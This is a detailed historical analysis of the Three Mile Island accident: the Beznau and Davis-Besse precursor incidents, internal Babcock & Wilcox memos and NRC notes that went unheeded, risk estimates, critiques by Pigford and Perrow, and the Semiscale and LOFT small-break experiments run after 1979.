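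On 20 August 1974, a turbine at the Beznau plant in Switzerland shut down while the reactor was at full power. The pressure rose and both relief valves opened. One stuck open because a slug of water had broken its cast-iron frame. Steam formed in the hot leg, and the pressurizer level went off the top of the scale. The operators saw within two or three minutes that the valve was open and shut the block valve. The steam then collapsed and the level fell, but it was low enough for high-pressure injection (HPI) to start only after about 12 minutes.

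Westinghouse concluded that the plant had behaved as expected. It calculated that operators had about 50 minutes to start the pumps by hand before core damage began, and analysts usually considered 20 minutes enough for such an action. Its plants also had a direct indication of the relief valve's position, which Three Mile Island lacked. These were fair arguments for Beznau, where the crew had needed only a few minutes. But Westinghouse's case depended on operators recognising the leak, and its own simulator showed the level falling more slowly than usual instead of rising.

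The company changed its newer design so that low pressure alone would start HPI, but left the older plants as they were. In 1972 it had told the AEC that HPI might not start after some small breaks, but not that the pressurizer level would rise. The NRC received no report on Beznau until after Three Mile Island, and the Swiss government's claim of confidentiality at first kept the details from the public.

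### Davis-Besse, 24 September 1977

Valves had also stuck at Babcock & Wilcox plants, including Oconee Unit 3 in South Carolina in June 1975. Three Mile Island Unit 2 itself lost coolant on 29 March 1978, when its PORV opened after a loss of control power. The event most similar to the later accident happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio.

Davis-Besse was still in start-up tests, at 9 percent power. At 9:34 p.m., a false signal cut off feedwater to one steam generator, and a control system then isolated both generators. The PORV opened as the pressure rose. A relay was missing from its control circuit, so the valve opened and shut about nine times and then stuck open. The control room indicated that it was shut, and the alarm printer was too far behind to be useful, as the printer at Three Mile Island would be.

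HPI started at about three minutes, and the operators stopped it at about six because the pressurizer level had returned to normal and was still rising. One emergency procedure called for throttling the pumps to hold the level, but another plant procedure called for keeping the pressure high enough to prevent steam from forming at the top of the hot leg, which required leaving the pumps on. At about nine minutes the level was off the scale and the pressure had steadied. The crew realised that the water in the circuit was boiling, but not that the valve was open. At about 22 minutes, an alarm for high pressure in the containment building led one of them to work out that the valve was open, and he closed the block valve.

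About 11,000 gallons (42,000 litres) of water had escaped as steam. The main damage was to insulation on a steam generator. The reactor had run for the equivalent of only one day at full power, so its decay heat was very low.

Terry Harpster, an NRC inspector, spent about a week reviewing the incident. He was concerned that the operators had relied entirely on the pressurizer level, but he did not raise this because his work was mainly about the plant's physical problems. He also thought it unreasonable to expect something similar elsewhere, because the control system that started the trouble was unique to Davis-Besse. But any Babcock & Wilcox plant could have a stuck PORV and a rising pressurizer level from another cause.

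### The memos by Kelly and Dunn

Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to Davis-Besse for two days. Back at the company's offices in Lynchburg, Virginia, he described the incident to about thirty colleagues. Afterwards Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling, told him that stopping HPI in other circumstances could have damaged the core. Kelly's testimony is in the *Transcript of Proceedings* (1979) of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island.

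In October, after another incident involving HPI at Davis-Besse, Kelly asked the company's simulator instructors how they taught operators to decide when to stop the pumps. They said they taught operators to check level, pressure and temperature together first, and could not understand why the Davis-Besse crew had done otherwise. On 1 November 1977 Kelly sent seven people a memo that proposed guidelines for customers and asked for comments, but none of them replied.

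Kelly did get an answer from Frank Walters, in the department that advised customers. Walters wrote that the operators had responded correctly given their training, which was based on an assumption he shared, that level and pressure would move in the same direction during a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA). His answer contradicted what the instructors had told Kelly and described more accurately what crews had learned. Kelly thought Walters had misunderstood the question, and took the matter to Dunn without going back to Walters or the instructors.

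Dunn wrote to the company's licensing manager, James Taylor, on 9 February 1978. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, Dunn (1978) explains that operators cannot tell from a level reading when it is safe to stop the pumps. The core depends on both the water already in the circuit and the injected flow, which falls when the pressure rises. Pumps that keep up with the heat at one moment may therefore fall short later. If the same thing had happened in a reactor at full power, with fuel that had been in use longer, he thought it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, with possible fuel damage.

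He proposed that operators stop HPI only in one of two situations:

- Low pressure injection has started, delivers more than the HPI pumps can, and has been stable for about 10 minutes.
- The pressure is back at its normal value (2,200 or 2,250 pounds per square inch, about 15.3 MPa or more) and the hot leg is no hotter than normal (605 or 630°F, that is 318 or 332°C, depending on the plant).

At 15.3 MPa water boils at about 344°C, so a crew that met the pressure and temperature limits would know that the water in the hot leg was at least 10°C below boiling. They could check this by reading two instruments, without calculating anything. Neither situation existed when the crew at Three Mile Island throttled the pumps.

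An obvious objection to leaving the pumps on was that they might fill the pressurizer. When a member of the President's Commission asked Kelly what harm leaving them on would do, he said water would go out through the relief valves and continue to cool the core, and he agreed that this was of no real consequence.

According to *Designations from the President's Commission Deposition of Bert M. Dunn* (1979), Dunn sent a follow-up memo on 16 February 1978 confirming wording he had agreed with someone in the customer department. Kelly read it and thought the problem was solved. A manager in that department wrote to Kelly's manager on 3 August, but Dunn did not see that memo before the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inquiry group found that Kelly, Dunn and Dunn's colleague Robert Jones all mistakenly believed the guidance had gone out to the utilities.

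### Michelson's report and Novak's note

Carlyle Michelson, a nuclear engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, reached a similar conclusion through calculation. He had long been concerned about how Babcock & Wilcox plants would cope with very small breaks. Among other issues, he warned that the dip in the surge line could hold water in the pressurizer and mislead operators about the rest of the circuit.

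In the autumn of 1977 Michelson gave a handwritten copy of his report to Jesse Ebersole, a close friend who sat on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Michelson was a consultant to the committee but did not submit the report to it. Ebersole used it in a question to an Oregon utility about how operators would interpret the pressurizer level, and passed the report to Sanford Israel, a supervisor at the NRC. Ebersole did not follow up, and the inquiry group called both men "painfully naive" for expecting a handwritten draft to get more than a cursory reading.

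TVA sent the report to Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978. The company's first technical reply is dated 23 January 1979, nine months later. According to the inquiry group, the reply was slow because the company thought its earlier analyses already covered the issues. Jones briefed Dunn on the report, and Dunn testified that he noticed a small part of it overlapped with his own concern but did not find this especially significant. Dunn's unit then had evidence of the same danger from both Dunn and an independent analyst.

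At the NRC, Israel drew on Davis-Besse, Michelson's report and Ebersole's question to draft a note that his branch chief, Thomas Novak, signed on 10 January 1978. In it, Novak asked the staff who reviewed licence applications to check that operators would have adequate information on when to stop HPI. But the request applied to future plants, and the NRC did not write to the utilities whose reactors were already running.

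In 1978, Babcock & Wilcox wrote its site managers a letter that may even have misled operators. The letter followed a loss of instrument power at the Rancho Seco plant in California and said that "pressurizer level and RCS pressure assure that the Reactor Coolant System is filled". Those two readings cannot show whether the water is boiling unless the temperature is also known. The company did not send the letter to Three Mile Island.

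James Creswell, an NRC inspector for Davis-Besse, was still pressing his concerns at the time of the accident. On 8 January 1979 he submitted six concerns about similar plants through official channels, and in March he took some of them to two NRC commissioners in person.

### How often should a valve have stuck?

WASH-1400 contained enough data for a forecast. Its authors estimated that a plant would lose its main feedwater three times a year, and that a relief valve would fail to close after 1 percent of openings, with a possible error of a factor of ten either way. By March 1979, Babcock & Wilcox plants had run for about 30 reactor-years:

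3 losses of feedwater a year × 30 reactor-years × 0.01 ≈ 0.9 stuck valves

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980) sent Congress a similar estimate by Frank Rowsome of the NRC staff. He thought that an analyst who knew how often the valve opened in these plants would have predicted between zero and five stuck valves after a loss of feedwater, most likely one. There were two, at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. The NRC staff had counted three failures, but a broader count gave nine stuck valves at Babcock & Wilcox plants. Nine plants were running and the valve opened about five times a year in each, so even the 1 percent rate implies a stuck valve at one of them about every two years.

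A damaged core required more to go wrong. Edward Abbott, John Bickel and William Kastenberg, who worked for the committee, drew a new event tree for these plants because WASH-1400's own trees omitted important steps. They started with three losses of feedwater a year. In a telephone survey, the plants reported that they kept the PORV blocked about half the time, so the analysts halved that figure. They then used the manufacturer's failure rate of 3 percent:

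3 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.045 stuck valves per plant per year

The rest depended on the crew. From the ranges in WASH-1400, the analysts took a 0.3 chance that one operator under stress would wrongly cut HPI, and a 0.5 chance that he would fail to close the block valve in time. They followed WASH-1400 in assuming that three people in the control room acted independently and that all three had to make the same mistake. The probabilities are then 0.3³ = 0.027 for cutting HPI and 0.5³ = 0.125 for failing to close the valve, and the estimate comes to one accident in about 6,600 plant-years.

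But they added that in practice the shift supervisor makes the final decision, and that it was not clear the Davis-Besse operators had made an error, since they had followed a procedure. The table shows the results of the same calculation under other assumptions about the crew.

| Assumption about the crew | Chance of cutting HPI | Chance of missing the block valve | Accidents per plant-year | Expected in 30 plant-years |
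|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people judge independently | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.00015 | 0.005 |
| One person decides for all | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.2 |
| Training tells them to cut HPI | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.7 |

The assumption about the crew changes the result by a factor of about 150. Analysts at Électricité de France, the French state utility, found an even wider gap. Their estimate for the accident was about 3 in 10 million using WASH-1400's method, and 6 in 1,000 once they linked the events through operator errors. The crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had the same readings and both cut the flow, so the bottom row is closest to what happened.

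Based on WASH-1400, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that an accident like this one should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had run. That is reasonable for a small leak but too strong for a badly damaged core, because WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 2 percent over 400 reactor-years. To expect the leak to damage the core so badly, someone would also have had to know how crews had learned to treat the pressurizer level.

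### Why nobody acted

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inquiry group thought that the industry and the NRC had judged incidents almost entirely by how the hardware performed. Designers worry much more that a pump or valve will fail to work when needed than that it will start for no reason. The group wrote that the industry and the NRC had wrongly applied the same thinking to operators, asking whether an operator would act when he should but hardly asking whether he might do something harmful. Neither the NRC nor the manufacturers systematically reviewed the emergency procedures that plants actually used, where they would have found the instruction to throttle.

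The warnings also went through channels that did not require a reply. Babcock & Wilcox had a formal system for reporting possible safety problems, which would have brought the matter to management and required a resolution. Kelly did not use it because he was not sure he had found a safety problem and thought Dunn was better placed to judge. He also left the licensing department off his distribution list. Dunn wrote to the licensing manager, but then settled the wording with another department and heard no more.

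No NRC office had the job of searching plant incidents for general lessons. Saul Levine, the research director, and a colleague from another office had proposed creating one about three years before the accident. Levine told the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island that various people in the agency fought the idea, but that after the accident "there was no fighting it any more" (*Deposition of Saul Levine*, 1979). According to the NRC, a programme to analyse accident precursors began at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the summer of 1979.

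Some of the neglect was deliberate. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed eight investigations in *Three Mile Island* and concluded that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but, given its approach to licensing, had not considered most of them important. If regulators believed that analyzing a large break covered all smaller ones, they had little reason to follow up on a memo about a pressurizer gauge.

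### Do the warnings stand out only in hindsight?

After any accident, investigators who search the files will probably find somebody who had foreseen it, because they know which memos to look for. Nobody collects the memos that raised equally serious worries about accidents that never happened. Harpster alone came back from Davis-Besse with several concerns, most of them unrelated to the operators. The Special Inquiry Group chose its precursors by their connection with Three Mile Island, so its list cannot show how many other warnings also needed the same engineers' time.

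Probabilities calculated after an accident have a similar weakness. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called them "ill-defined", because the answer depends on which other sequences of events the analyst groups with the one that occurred. A stuck relief valve somewhere in the Babcock & Wilcox fleet was close to certain, even though the exact chain of events at Three Mile Island, from the clogged resin to the tag over a warning light, was almost impossible.

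This objection is strong against the warnings from before 1977. Dopchie's letter concerned another manufacturer's plant, and the crew at Beznau dealt with the leak in minutes. WASH-1400 identified small breaks as a class but did not describe a crew turning off the pumps in response to one.

Abbott and his colleagues claimed that analysts could have produced their estimate before the accident, since the data and the method already existed. One objection is that this relies on hindsight, because the accident showed which branches to draw. But that objection is much weaker after Davis-Besse, which had shown nearly all of them by September 1977: the loss of feedwater, the stuck valve, the rising level and the crew stopping HPI. Only the long failure to close the block valve was missing. Dunn saw where this could lead and wrote it down 13 months before the accident.

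Babcock & Wilcox could have acted on Dunn's rule without deciding that this was the most likely accident. It only had to decide whether the rule was right and then send its customers a page of instructions, which would have cost almost nothing even if no valve had ever stuck again. Dunn took his two memos out of his files about a day after the accident. Within roughly a week the NRC issued a bulletin that, by his account, contained essentially the same rule.

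## Would earlier small-break tests have prevented the accident?

Bert Dunn worked out his rule for the cooling pumps without any new experiment, using only an account of the incident at Davis-Besse and an understanding of how water boils. It therefore isn't obvious that a lack of experiments caused the accident at Three Mile Island. Anyone who blames the testing programme has to believe that more small-break tests would have included a leak as small as the one through the pilot-operated relief valve (PORV), that the test would have shown the pressurizer filling while the circuit lost water, and that somebody would have passed the result on to control rooms before March 1979.

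### Would anyone have chosen the right hole?

If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had moved its small-break tests forward by a few years and changed nothing else, Semiscale, the electrically heated rig, might have run several in 1976 and 1977. The hole would most likely have been in a cold leg, where licensing analysts looked for the worst case, and far larger than the PORV's opening. Semiscale's actual programme supports this guess. When the team returned to small breaks in January 1979, almost 16 months after a PORV stuck open at Davis-Besse, it repeated its 1975 test, with a hole dozens of times too large to represent a relief valve.

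A test of a small cold-leg break might even have made matters worse, because pressure and pressurizer level fall together in such a leak. The result would have seemed to confirm the rule that led the crew to throttle the pumps.

An earlier test would have been useful only if someone had requested a leak from the top of the pressurizer. But the engineers with a reason to request one, such as Dunn, already knew roughly how it would affect the water level. The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) reactor ran a test with such a leak in May 1979, by which time the industry knew why it mattered.

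### Would the result have looked alarming?

If the Idaho teams had tested a leak from the top of the pressurizer, its water level would almost certainly have risen. The effect begins as soon as steam escapes, and it doesn't depend on the details of the pipework. Westinghouse had calculated it in 1971 for its own plants, and crews had since seen it in Switzerland and Ohio. Neither Idaho rig could have reproduced the later hours of an accident in a Babcock & Wilcox plant, when steam blocks the high bend in the hot leg, but the level gauge misled the Three Mile Island crew in the first few minutes.

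It is much less certain that anyone would have seen a danger in the result. Experimenters and regulators judged a test mainly by how hot the cladding became, and with high pressure injection (HPI) running as designed, it would probably have stayed cool. The test report would have described a mild accident, with the rising pressurizer level as one curve among many. To show the danger, the experimenters would have had to cut the injection when the level rose, as a trained crew would have done, but nobody was planning tests in which operators made things worse.

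The Davis-Besse incident in Ohio was better evidence about the water level than any test rig could supply, because it happened at full scale, in the right kind of plant, with a real crew. But that reactor had very little decay heat, so the incident was easy to dismiss, and Dunn had only his own judgement about what would have happened at full power. A test with realistic decay heat, an open valve at the top of the pressurizer and throttled pumps would have replaced that judgement with a measurement. The equipment could have run such a test, since the Semiscale team recreated the accident afterwards.

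### Would it have reached the control rooms?

The 1975 Semiscale test suggests how slowly people could act on a test result. The manufacturers' poor predictions of it might have made people ask how well anyone understood small breaks, but the team took 38 months to repeat the test. The accident came only 18 months after the Davis-Besse incident, so if that incident had prompted a test, follow-up at the same pace would have come too late.

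Regulators had acted quickly on experiments before. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission issued new criteria about three months after the Semiscale tests in which the injected water missed the core. A test showing that a core overheated after a valve stuck open might have had a similar effect. The NRC would have had the result itself, so it couldn't have got lost between two departments of a manufacturer, as Dunn's memos did.

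On the other hand, the NRC already had its own warning, Thomas Novak's note, but sent it only to the staff who reviewed new plants. A test report could have gone to the same staff, or to the specialists who maintained the computer codes.

The NRC's planned tests would probably not have prevented the accident even if they had been run a few years earlier. A test in early 1978 modelled on the Davis-Besse incident, with someone throttling the pumps, might have prevented it. Even then, Babcock & Wilcox or the NRC would have had to send the plants a page of instructions, which either could have done without the test.

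### Pigford's objection

Thomas Pigford, a professor of nuclear engineering who served on the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, put much less weight on the neglect of small breaks than his colleagues did. In his *Supplemental View* to the commission's report, he agreed that such accidents needed more analysis and planning. But he wrote that the possibility of this type of accident was "known and had been analyzed and predicted", so it gave no grounds for new fears about reactors. He thought the equipment had performed well enough that the accident would have been minor without the human errors.

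He blamed poor training, the many people who had failed to act on earlier incidents, and procedures that gave operators no step-by-step way to get from the instrument readings to the cause. Plants expected operators to follow written procedures closely, so a crew had little to go on when the procedures didn't help them identify a problem. He thought the instruments had enough range for a diagnosis, but that the control room displayed only part of that range, and in some ways badly.

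Pigford is right that specialists knew about this kind of accident. The NRC's risk study had ranked small breaks among the largest sources of risk, and engineers at two companies had described the misleading water level. But his claim is too strong if he also meant the documents that plants relied on, because the safety analysis reports for operating plants left out the small breaks in which the pressure stalls or rises again.

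Pigford also disputes the idea that the emphasis on large breaks left the operators unprepared for so much hydrogen. Typical large-break calculations predict little hydrogen, and the commission's wording could suggest that this was the reason. Pigford argues that a calculation for any size of break will predict large amounts of hydrogen if it cuts the emergency water as far as the crew did. He is right about the physics, so analyzing smaller breaks while still assuming that the pumps ran would not have prepared anyone for the hydrogen.

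But the focus on large breaks, which are over before a crew can act, made it look reasonable to leave the operators out of the analysis. Pigford doesn't address this connection between the size of the break and the behaviour of the crew.

His view of equipment failures also differs from the commission's. The commission had criticised the NRC for not requiring applicants to analyse two independent failures. According to Pigford, the "single-failure" rule has a confusing name, because it makes analysts assume at least three things going wrong:

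- the component failure that starts the accident;
- the loss of either the outside electricity supply or the plant's own;
- the failure of whichever active component would make the result worst.

Analysts were also not allowed to count on active equipment without the "safety-related" label. Pigford therefore thought the label was not to blame for the neglect of the PORV. He argued that the analyses had gone wrong by ignoring how poor training and procedures could turn a stuck PORV into a serious accident. He also thought the NRC had missed the possibility that ordinary equipment might require the safety systems to act too often. The relief valves in Babcock & Wilcox plants were a good example of such equipment.

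### What procedure writers and instructors lacked

The gap in testing and analysis did more harm in the years before Davis-Besse than in the 18 months after it. Licensing analysts studied only cold-leg breaks at least several times larger than the PORV's opening, so they did not need to plot pressurizer level over time for a leak through that valve. Anyone writing an emergency procedure for a stuck-open PORV had no standard analysis that treated the failure as a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA). Instructors had no worked example in which their rule about pressurizer level failed, and the simulator couldn't produce one.

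The best evidence for this is Frank Walters's reply to Joseph Kelly, which defended the Davis-Besse crew by assuming that level and pressure move together. Every case Walters had worked with had probably fitted that assumption. People who have seen a rule hold many times may blame an exception on a fault in the plant or something peculiar to the incident.

One of Pigford's complaints about the NRC was its "overwhelming emphasis on conservative models and assumptions". He wanted realistic analyses so that engineers could learn how large the safety margins were. Such analyses would also have shown procedure writers what a crew would see during an accident.

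None of this required a new test facility. A fairly rough calculation can show the level rising, and Westinghouse had made one eight years before the accident. But its simulator kept showing the level falling, so analysis alone might not have changed what operators learned.

The missing analysis explains well how operators came to learn a bad rule and why the rule survived, but it explains less well why the rule was still in force in March 1979. By then, Babcock & Wilcox had a full-scale example of the problem and a proposed correction in its files.

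### Perrow's normal accidents

Pigford thought that better training, procedures and use of experience could prevent a repetition. Charles Perrow, an organisational theorist who had written a paper for the President's Commission, doubted it. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he called the industry's new training programme, improved equipment and design changes "all useful, if minor, steps".

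The argument Perrow developed in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* depends on two properties of a technology. Its parts may interact in ways that the designers didn't intend and the operators can't see, which Perrow calls interactive complexity. It may also be tightly coupled. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary on a US government patient safety site, explains that a tightly coupled process depends on time and has to be completed within a certain period once it starts. In a plant with both properties, small failures can combine faster than anyone can make sense of them. Because no component or person is perfect, small failures will keep occurring, and sooner or later some of them will combine into a serious accident. Perrow calls these accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

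Three Mile Island was his main example. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on theories of accidents, quotes his verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". On this view, earlier tests could have eliminated at most one of a great many possible combinations of failures.

Andrew Hopkins has argued against normal accident theory in two papers. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he objects that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too poorly defined to settle which accidents it covers, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he questions the theory's central example, setting Perrow's technological explanation against one that traces major accidents to failures of management. The systems engineer Nancy Leveson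 takes a position between them. According to Understanding Society, she addresses the same features of complex systems as Perrow but is more confident that engineers and organisations can improve matters.

Some of what happened on 28 March fits Perrow's description. Closed feedwater valves, a stuck relief valve, and a misleading light and gauge combined within minutes. Experienced engineers who joined the crew later were also confused.

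The accident fits the rest of the theory poorly. A plant is much less tightly coupled in a small break than in a large one. The crew had more than an hour and a half before the last main pumps stopped, and could have saved the core in that time by turning the injection back up. The interaction was also understandable, since the Davis-Besse crew had found their open valve and Dunn had described the danger in advance. Hopkins's emphasis on management fits these facts better.

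Perrow could accept all this and still reply that some other combination of failures would have caused an accident elsewhere. That reply is hard to test because his theory doesn't predict how often such accidents should occur. No American power reactor has had a core melt since 1979, which favours his critics but can't refute the theory. Perrow does give a good reason to doubt that any test programme could cover every combination of failures. But most of the combination that caused the Three Mile Island accident had already occurred at a sister plant, and both the NRC and the manufacturer had the details.

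## What did the small-break tests after 1979 find?

The first experiments prompted by the accident began while it was still going on. On 30 and 31 March 1979, while engineers in Pennsylvania worried about a gas bubble under the lid of the reactor vessel, the Semiscale team in Idaho ran two tests of how such gas would behave as pressure fell. By July the team had run eight more tests, all attempts to re-create the first hours of the accident.

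Small breaks soon became the main subject of testing at both Idaho facilities. Loomis's 1985 summary of the Semiscale work lists 40 tests of small breaks and related accidents, all but two of them run after Three Mile Island. The February 1979 plan scheduled no small-break test at LOFT until 1981, but by the end of 1980 LOFT had run most of a new series of them.

### Re-creating the accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked for the re-creation, which Larson, Loomis and Shumway (1979) describe in *Semiscale Simulations of the Three Mile Island Transient*. Semiscale was a model of a Westinghouse plant, so the team altered it to behave more like a Babcock & Wilcox one. They added a hole less than a millimetre wide to represent the pilot-operated relief valve (PORV) and rebuilt the surge line below the pressurizer to include the dip it has in a Babcock & Wilcox plant. They fitted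 a pipe and check valve to represent the vent valves of a Babcock & Wilcox vessel, which let steam pass directly from above the core to the side where cold water enters. The rig's steam generators held far too much water for its size, so the team drained them at the start of each run.

They then followed the plant's sequence of events as far as they knew it. The feedwater stopped, the relief valve opened and stayed open, and high pressure injection (HPI) ran for only about a minute. The main pumps stopped at 6,000 seconds (100 minutes). The rig held 150 kg of water at the start and lost 72 kg between 2,000 and 6,000 seconds, but the rods stayed cool as long as the pumps ran. Less than eight minutes after the pumps stopped, the top of the core was dry. The pressurizer remained full until the power to the rods shut off automatically to protect them.

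Superheated steam, which is hotter than the boiling point, must have passed over something hot and dry. It appeared in the rig's hot legs at about the same time as it had at Three Mile Island, which suggested that the plant's core had also begun to dry out soon after the last pumps stopped. The similar timing is less striking because the team had switched off the pumps at the same moment as the plant's operators, and Larson and colleagues thought the timing depended mainly on how much water had left through the relief valve.

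To estimate how hot the real fuel had become, the team combined the steam cooling rates measured in the rig at each water level with an estimate of the level in the plant's core, based partly on a neutron detector outside the vessel. They calculated a cladding temperature above 1,230°C, past the licensing limit, at a height of 3.2 m, about half a metre below the top of the core. Below 2.9 m the calculated temperature stayed under about 730°C.

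On this estimate, serious damage could have affected the top three-quarters of a metre of the core. The actual cavity was twice as deep, and nearly half the core had melted. The estimate left out reactions between the cladding and the metal grids that hold the rods, as well as the effect of damaged rods blocking the flow of steam. By 1985 Loomis was reporting a higher temperature from the same tests, above 1,700°C. The re-creation matched the time at which the core dried out well, but it underestimated how much of the core was destroyed.

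### What heat loss did to the results

To make up for the heat lost through Semiscale's pipes, the team ran the rods in the re-creation at more than the scaled decay heat. Larson and colleagues did not consider this a suitable long-term answer. Extra power in the core can replace the lost heat, but not where it leaked out. The water at the bottom of the vessel was about 10°C below its boiling point, probably colder than at Three Mile Island. Water that doesn't boil makes no froth, and froth cools the part of a rod above the settled water.

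In later Semiscale tests, the choice of correction for heat loss affected whether the rods heated up. The team ran a break of 2.5 percent of the cold leg's cross-section, with typical emergency cooling, and the rods did not heat up. When they repeated the test with extra core power to make up for the lost heat, the rods reached 527°C. A second pair of tests imitated a LOFT experiment with the same size of break. The rods again did not heat up without the extra power, but reached 507°C with it.

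These temperatures are far below the licensing limit, so neither result pointed to a damaged core. But small-break tests are often meant to show whether the core dries out at all, and here that depended on how the team replaced the heat. Extra core power may have exaggerated the danger, since it makes more steam in the core than decay heat would. When the team rebuilt the rig with full-height steam generators in both loops and put heaters on the pipes, the 2.5 percent break no longer heated the rods.

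### LOFT's new series

LOFT had real nuclear fuel and lost less of its heat. Its new tests were labeled L3, except for the last one in the table.

| Test | Date | Break | Main pumps | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L3-0 | 31 May 1979 | Open relief valve | Stopped at the start | Produced almost no heat |
| L3-1 | 20 November 1979 | Cold leg, 2.5 percent (a 4-inch pipe) | Stopped at the start | Stayed covered |
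| L3-2 | 7 February 1980 | Cold leg, a 1-inch pipe | Stopped after 17 seconds | Stayed covered |
| L3-5 | September 1980 | Cold leg, 2.5 percent | Stopped at the start | Stayed covered |
| L3-6 | December 1980 | Cold leg, 2.5 percent | Left running | Stayed cool while the pumps ran |
| L8-1 | Directly after L3-6 | The same | Stopped late | Dried out |

The accident changed the programme's aims. Linebarger's *Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L3-2* (1980) lists eleven questions for the new series. Several concern control-room operators, whom the objectives for the large-break tests had left out. One was whether operators must act at certain moments to protect the core, and another was whether there are "operator/equipment actions that must not occur". The planners also wanted to know which of a commercial plant's instruments would give a crew useful information.

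L3-0 demonstrated most clearly the effect that had misled the crew at Three Mile Island. The pressurizer level fell for 48 seconds after the relief valve opened. Then the water elsewhere in the circuit reached its boiling point, and 25 seconds later the gauge read full and stayed there for more than 20 minutes. LOFT's surge line had no dip, so the test showed that a pressurizer can fill this way without one. Leach and Linebarger also found that the gauge read too high because nobody had corrected it for the water's temperature.

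The team left the data from L3-0 unprocessed for three weeks so that modellers could finish their calculations without seeing the outcome. It gave them only an early part of the record, because the flow through the valve was otherwise too uncertain. All the codes reproduced the first fall in pressure, while steam was leaving through the valve, but none was accurate later, when water or a mixture of steam and water was leaving. The codes also predicted that the water level in the pressurizer would drop and then climb quickly, but only two versions of RELAP4 calculated that the pressurizer would fill. The newer RELAP5 and TRAC, a code from the Los Alamos laboratory, did not.

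In L3-1, water escaped through the break faster than high-pressure injection could replace it. The core flood tanks made up the difference once the pressure fell far enough. The test later became an international standard problem, which analysts in several countries calculated with their own codes.

L3-2 was closer in scale to a stuck relief valve. The test was meant to show what happens when the leak and the injected flow are of similar size. The reactor was running at 49 MW when the team opened a hole 4 mm across, and for more than an hour the circuit slowly lost water. At 4,118 seconds, as planned, the operators released steam from the secondary side of the steam generator. This lowered the boiling point there, so the steam generator drew more heat from the reactor circuit and the circuit's pressure fell faster. Within about a minute and a half, the injected flow matched the leak. The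 operators brought the reactor to a cold shutdown six and a half hours after the break, and the fuel was never hotter than the boiling point of the water around it.

The codes predicted the right events in the right order but were badly wrong about the early timing:

| Event in L3-2 | Measured | RELAP4 | RELAP5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shuts down | 13 s | 46 s | 94 s |
| HPI starts | 34 s | 88 s | 127 s |
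| Pressurizer empties | 136 s | 359 s | 400 s |
| Water above the core reaches its boiling point | 180 s | 440 s | 450 s |

Much more water left the circuit in the first minutes than anyone had calculated. An operator relying on such a calculation for a one-inch leak would have expected the pressurizer to empty in six minutes, but it emptied in two. Linebarger could not say whether the codes were at fault. They might have underestimated the flow through the hole, or water might have escaped by another route into the tank where the team measured it. The facility had at least two unplanned leaks that day. One let water pass between the hot and cold sides of the broken loop, and the other let steam out of the steam generator.

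L3-2 also tested a meter that the crew at Three Mile Island had lacked, which showed how far the water was below its boiling point. Its reading could be wrong by 5°C either way, so it was hard to use when the water was close to boiling. The operators instead used other instruments to work out by hand when the water had stopped boiling. The meter also did not show how much water was left once boiling had begun.

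### Should the main pumps keep running?

At Three Mile Island the core dried out only after the last main pumps stopped, which suggested that operators should keep the pumps on. Within about a week of the accident, the NRC told Babcock & Wilcox plants that if high-pressure injection (HPI) started while the main pumps were running, operators should leave at least one pump running in each loop.

The manufacturers' calculations that summer gave the opposite result for some break sizes. With the pumps off, steam and water separate, and the water settles in the low parts of the circuit. Once the water level in the cold leg drops below the hole, mostly steam escapes, which carries away much less mass. Running pumps keep mixing the water with the steam and pushing the mixture past the hole, so the circuit goes on losing liquid. The fuel stays cooled at first, because even a thin mixture removes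 heat well if it moves fast enough.

When the pumps stop, the water they had spread around the circuit falls to the bottom of the vessel, and there may be too little to cover the core. A crew cannot count on the pumps to keep running, because steam makes them shake and they need outside power. The calculations showed that stopping the pumps at a bad moment could overheat the core, but stopping them at the very beginning would not.

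On 26 July 1979 the NRC reversed its instruction and told operators to stop all the main pumps at once when a reactor had shut down and low pressure had started HPI. Operators followed this rule for more than a year before LOFT tested it directly.

Tests L3-5 and L3-6 had the same break and differed mainly in the use of the pumps. In L3-5 the team stopped the pumps at the start, and the core stayed covered. In L3-6 the pumps ran for about 40 minutes. The circuit lost more water than in L3-5, as the manufacturers had predicted, but the moving mixture of steam and water kept the fuel cool. The team then stopped the pumps, which began test L8-1. The remaining water drained, the upper part of the core dried out, and the fuel heated up until the operators refilled the vessel. L8-1 reproduced, at small scale and under control, what happened at Three Mile Island after the operators stopped the last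 pumps at 5:41 a.m. on the day of the accident.

Five Semiscale tests of pump operation, all with 2.5 percent breaks, gave more mixed results. Three had a break in the cold leg and compared stopping the pumps early, stopping them late and never stopping them. The rods heated up only when the pumps were stopped early, reaching 487°C. In the two tests with a break in the hot leg, the rods stayed cool whether the pumps ran or not.

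This seems to favour leaving the pumps on. Loomis, weighing the results from both facilities, still concluded that operators should turn them off, so that the pumps would stop pushing cold-leg water out of the break. He thought the point where emergency water enters the circuit mattered to the comparison, and that engineers needed more integral tests to understand it fully. In 1985 he still listed the question among his recommended experiments.

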